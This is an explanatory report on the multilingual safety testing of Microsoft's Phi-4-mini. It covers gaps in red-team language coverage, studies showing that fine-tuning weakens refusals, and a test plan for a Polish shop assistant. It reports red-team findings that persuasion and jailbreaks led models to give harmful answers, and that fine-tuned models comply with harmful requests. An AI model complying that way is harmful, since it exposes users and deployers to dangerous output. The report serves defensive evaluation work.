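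The red team attacked the model in Arabic, Thai and Russian, but Microsoft reports translating its safety data only into Tier 1 languages. Some of the extra data based on the red team's feedback may have been in these three languages.

Phi-4-mini has good defect rates in French and Italian, with its lowest in Italian, but automated tests can easily miss weaknesses that a persuasive person would find. When the red team tested Phi-4-multimodal, it found that persuasive techniques could lead that model to give undesirable answers, mostly in French and Italian. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* includes this finding in its section on audio, so it may not apply to written prompts. It may still be relevant to Phi-4-mini because the two models share a language model.

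For a separate speech test, Microsoft matched the Tier 1 languages to particular places: Portuguese to Brazil, Chinese to mainland China, and Spanish to Spain and Mexico. If the text tests used the same places, their results are weaker evidence of how the model behaves for users in Portugal, Taiwan or Argentina.

### The launch post's broader claim

Microsoft's launch post suggests much wider testing than the model card does. It describes red-team methods that involve "native speakers of all supported languages" and cover cybersecurity, national security, fairness and violence. Taken literally, that would mean the red team tested 23 languages, while the card lists eight. Two of the post's subjects are also missing from the four listed in the card.

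Both documents could still be accurate. The launch post describes methods "developed over previous Phi models", so native speakers may have helped design attacks over several releases, while the red team tested Phi-4-mini itself in eight languages. This explanation fits the subjects, because the red team had already tested the Phi-3 models on cybersecurity, but it fits the languages less well. The red team tested the original Phi-3 models only in English, and its work on Phi-3.5-MoE adds only Dutch to the card's eight languages, for a total of nine.

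"Supported" may also have a narrower meaning in the launch post, which also covers Phi-4-multimodal. That model supports only the eight Tier 1 languages for speech, and the red team evidently tested it in French and Italian. Or the card may leave out some of the work, since the launch post mentions external experts as well as Microsoft's own.

The explanation about methods seems the most likely, because the card introduces its list with the words "For this release" and the launch post is much vaguer. Which explanation is right makes little difference to a deployment decision, because even if the tests took place, Microsoft has published no red-team findings for Polish or Finnish, and none on cybersecurity or national security for Phi-4-mini in any language.

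### Independent tests

Nobody seems to have published an independent multilingual safety test of Phi-4-mini as of early December 2026. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) cites the technical report, but it studies bias against LGBTQ+ people in Dutch language models, not whether models comply with harmful requests.

Tests of other models give a rough idea of what a developer might find. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored the safety of 14 models from 0 to 1, first on English prompts and then on a full set in four languages. Among the 12 models without a perfect score, the average drop was only 0.03. Llama 3 8B, about twice the size of Phi-4-mini, fell from 0.61 to 0.53. English makes up a quarter of the full set, so the model's average score in the other three languages must be about 0.50.

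The gap can be much wider in a very small model. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B on 313 harmful prompts in each of eight languages. The model gave unsafe replies to 6 of them in English, 69 in Thai, 109 in Hebrew and 149 in Japanese. Phi-4-mini is about three times as large and had safety training in Japanese, so it should do better, at least in Japanese. Hebrew is more worrying because it is one of the twelve languages with no reported test. The paper's fix reduced unsafe replies in the other seven languages but raised the Hebrew count from 109 to 115.

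## Turning the card's warnings into checks before deployment

Polish is one of the twelve supported languages for which Microsoft reports no safety tests, so anyone who deploys Phi-4-mini in Polish has to test its safety themselves. Suppose an online shop in Poland wants an assistant that answers customers' questions and looks up orders through function calling. The card's "Responsible AI Considerations" describe what might go wrong but mostly don't explain how to test for it.

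### Who is responsible

Microsoft presents the card's advice as recommendations and adds that nothing in the card restricts the licence. The MIT licence requires users only to keep the copyright and licence notice with copies, and it disclaims any warranty or liability. A shop that skips every check therefore complies with the licence, but it may break consumer or data-protection law, which applies whatever the licence allows.

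Customers who rent the model through Azure still have this responsibility. Microsoft tells Azure customers to run their own safety evaluations, even for models it sells and has already evaluated.

### The card's warnings as tests

The card lists seven limitations:

| Limitation | What to test | Safeguard the card suggests | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of service | The same questions in English and everyday Polish, including messages typed without Polish accents | None specific | A correct answer in English but a wrong or garbled one in Polish |
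| Multilingual gaps | Harmful and harmless requests written by native speakers | Fine-tuning and suitable safeguards | The model refuses a request in English but complies in Polish |
| Stereotypes | Identical messages with the customer's name, sex or nationality changed | None specific | A customer with a Ukrainian name gets a less helpful reply |
| Offensive content | Angry, insulting or sexual messages | Extra safeguards for the particular use | The model returns the insults |
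| Unreliable information | Questions with known answers, and questions that the shop's documents don't cover | A search engine or retrieval from documents | The model invents a delivery date |
| Narrow code coverage | Code in other languages or with less common Python packages | Checking all API uses by hand | The code calls a function that doesn't exist |
| Long conversations | Chats of 20 turns or more | A limit on turns | The model repeats or contradicts itself |

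It also names five areas that developers should consider:

| Area | What to test | Safeguard the card suggests | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation of housing, jobs, credit and similar | Identical applications with personal details changed | Further assessment and techniques that reduce bias | Different decisions in identical cases |
| High-risk uses, such as legal or health advice | A sample of answers, with a qualified person grading them | Safeguards in the application | Confident advice that an expert would call dangerous |
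| Misinformation | Whether users know they are talking to an AI, and whether their complaints reach anyone | Telling users, collecting feedback, retrieval from documents | The same wrong answer keeps coming back |
| Harmful content | Attack prompts, with any filters switched on | Safety classifiers or a custom solution | A harmful reply reaches the user |
| Misuse | Requests for scams, spam or malware | Making sure the application complies with the law | The model writes a phishing email in the shop's name |

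The shop can avoid some of these risks by giving the assistant less to do. If a person decides on refunds and payment by instalments, for example, the allocation warning hardly applies.

### Checks for the Polish assistant

Native speakers should write the test messages themselves instead of translating English ones. Microsoft's automated safety tests are only a partial substitute, because the company advises that they work best in English, need human reviewers and do not replace manual red-teaming.

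The red team found that Phi-4-mini sometimes makes up function names, which ordinary code can catch. The shop declares its functions in the system message, and its own program decides whether to run each call. If the declared functions are `get_order_status` and `start_return` and the model calls `cancel_order`, the program should reject the call, return an error to the model stating that no such function exists, and pass the customer to a person if the next attempt also fails. It should not substitute the most similar declared name, because that could start a return nobody asked for.

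Even when the model names a valid function, it can supply the wrong input, such as another customer's order number. The program should take the customer's identity from the login, not from the model, and look up only that customer's orders.

To catch web addresses that the model invents, the shop can keep a list of approved pages and have the program remove any link that isn't on it. The program must compare the whole address, because a check for the shop's name alone would accept a stranger's site whose address includes that name.

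Facts such as return periods should come from company documents. The program searches them and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Microsoft's *Safety system message templates* include instructions to use only facts from the sources and to say when the sources don't contain the answer. Tests should include questions that the documents can't answer, because the model is more likely to invent answers to those. Azure has a tool for detecting claims that the sources don't support, but according to Microsoft it works only in English, so a Polish speaker has to compare the answers with the documents.

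Testers can hold long chats on several subjects, note when the answers start to go wrong, and limit conversation length to below that point. The limit also gives an attacker fewer turns for a multi-turn jailbreak, though some attacks need only a few.

The shop also needs to measure over-refusal in its other languages, because the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* gives a rate, about a fifth, only for English. Native speakers should supply harmless messages that look alarming. For example, a Polish customer might ask why their *bombki* arrived broken. The word means Christmas baubles but looks like "little bombs". If the model refuses 10 of 200 such messages, the measured rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 9%. When a model refuses too often, Microsoft suggests removing instructions that don't apply and stating what help is allowed.

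### How many test prompts are enough

For most of the other checks, the shop will hope to see no failures. Even if it sees none, the true failure rate may not be zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent prompts all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Independent prompts | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
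|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

So 300 clean results support the claim "below 1%", but only for prompts of the kind tested. Three hundred polite questions about parcels don't test how the assistant handles abuse. If the shop divides the 300 among six subjects, the bound for each subject is about 6%. Ten rewordings of one question are much weaker evidence than ten independent prompts. And if the shop fixes a failure, it needs new prompts for the next round, because the fix may work only on the old ones.

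The more people will use the assistant, the lower the bound should be. With 10,000 conversations a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 failures a month. When a program can mark the results, as it can with function names, running 3,000 prompts takes little work.

### Which content filters come with the model

A content filter is a separate classifier that checks the user's message, the model's reply or both. Microsoft's default set for text models on Azure looks for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm in both. It also looks for jailbreaks in messages and for protected text and code in replies. Whether the shop gets these filters depends on how it runs the model:

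| How the shop runs Phi-4-mini | Filters |
|---|---|
| Azure serverless API (Microsoft hosts the model and charges by use) | On by default, but the developer can switch them off |
| Azure managed compute (the shop pays by the hour for dedicated processors) | None built in; the developer must add them |
| Downloaded weights | None; the developer must add them |

According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, the filters in the first row do not work if the developer calls the model through an API other than Microsoft's Model Inference API.

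Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about which models the filters cover. Microsoft says its guardrails apply to models "sold by Azure", but its June 2026 retirement schedule lists Phi-4-mini under "partners and community", even though Microsoft made it. The page on default filters, however, includes all models except audio ones. The safest course is to send a few prompts that the filters should block and see whether they do.

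The filters don't cover all of the card's warnings. By default they block only content rated medium or high severity, and Microsoft classes stereotyping and some offensive language as low. A stricter threshold would catch more, but according to Microsoft's documentation for the older Azure portal, serverless deployments can't use custom filters. The filters also don't check function calls unless the developer builds an agent in Microsoft's agent service, where that feature is still in preview, so the shop's program still has to check function names.

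Polish is a weak point for the filters too. Microsoft trained and tested most of its filter models specifically on eight languages, the same eight as in Tier 1. The filters support Polish, but the quality may vary. The shop should therefore test both the filters and the model in Polish.

Developers who run the downloaded weights can still use Microsoft's filtering service, Azure AI Content Safety. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* explains that the service also works with open-source models and gives each text a severity score, so developers can choose what to block. But this sends customers' messages to Microsoft's cloud, which may defeat the purpose of running the model locally. A local classifier avoids that. For apps that run models on Windows, Microsoft also recommends blocklists, limits on input and output length, a gradual launch and a way to switch the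 feature off.

### Why fine-tuning means testing again

In the card, Microsoft encourages developers to fine-tune the model for their language and use case, but does not warn them that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when every training example is harmless. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on Phi-4-mini, but the evidence from other models is strong.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two models on everyday instructions and answers from a public dataset called Alpaca. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter, with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added parameters. The table shows the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe replies:

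| | Before | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

A developer could easily miss this damage in ordinary quality tests. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, Qwen's MMLU score fell by less than 5 points, and its BoolQ score by less than 1 point.

The tuned models apparently still detect harmful requests, but detecting them no longer leads to refusal. When Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's internal state from a safety-trained Llama into its fine-tuned version, they restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. This may be why so few safety examples are needed to repair the models. Ten brought unsafe replies back to 0% after tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after tuning on 5,000.

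*DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for the Phi family. It tested Phi-3-medium, an older model with 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA. After training on Alpaca, the model complied with 62% of harmful requests in one test set and 76% in another. Removing the riskiest fifth of the training examples cut these rates to 17% and 24%, while removing a random fifth left them at 59% and 70%. Most of the harmful compliance therefore probably came from the training data, not from a weakness the model already had. Qwen3-4B, which is close to Phi-4-mini in size, complied with 32% and 39% of the requests after the same training on the full dataset.

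Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can still weaken a model's safety. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on school mathematics substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, although less than harmful data did. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) found that models kept their safety behavior much better after fine-tuning when developers had built it into the main training run. Phi-4-mini's safety training came after that stage, so the model is probably of the more vulnerable kind.

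The loss of safety from fine-tuning also varies by chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless data, and both complied with more unsafe requests in every case. Repeating the same training with different random seeds produced compliance rates from 73% to 82% in the most extreme case. A developer therefore has to test the exact version that customers will use, not an earlier one trained the same way.

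Those tests should count both refusals and harmful replies. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), further training made a small Llama model comply more often, but its replies became less harmful, perhaps because they were less coherent.

The Polish shop should try retrieval first, since that adds company facts without changing the model. If it still needs fine-tuning, it can use LoRA and include some examples of refusals in the training data. After fine-tuning, it must repeat the safety tests in both Polish and English, because customers can switch languages. It should also measure over-refusal again, in case the added refusals made the model too cautious.

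### Whether developers should have to do this

Microsoft argues that developers should do these checks because they know their language and setting best. This is convincing for much of the list, since Microsoft can't test functions or a returns policy it has never seen, and only the shop can test its own modified version of the model.

Small teams can manage many of the Polish checks. A list of allowed functions takes a few lines of code, and reading 300 replies at two minutes each takes ten hours. Expert attacks need more resources, which a small team may lack. Microsoft recommends independent red-teaming, including by people from outside the organisation, for every high-risk system built on a large language model. Developers also have to know that a check is necessary, and Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers don't know that fine-tuning has made their models less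 safe.

The objection is strongest for tests that don't depend on the application. Every company using Phi-4-mini in Polish needs to know whether the model refuses plainly harmful requests in that language, and Microsoft could measure this once and publish the result. Until Microsoft does, a shop that can't afford thorough testing should limit the assistant to looking up orders and quoting company documents, and leave everything else to its staff.
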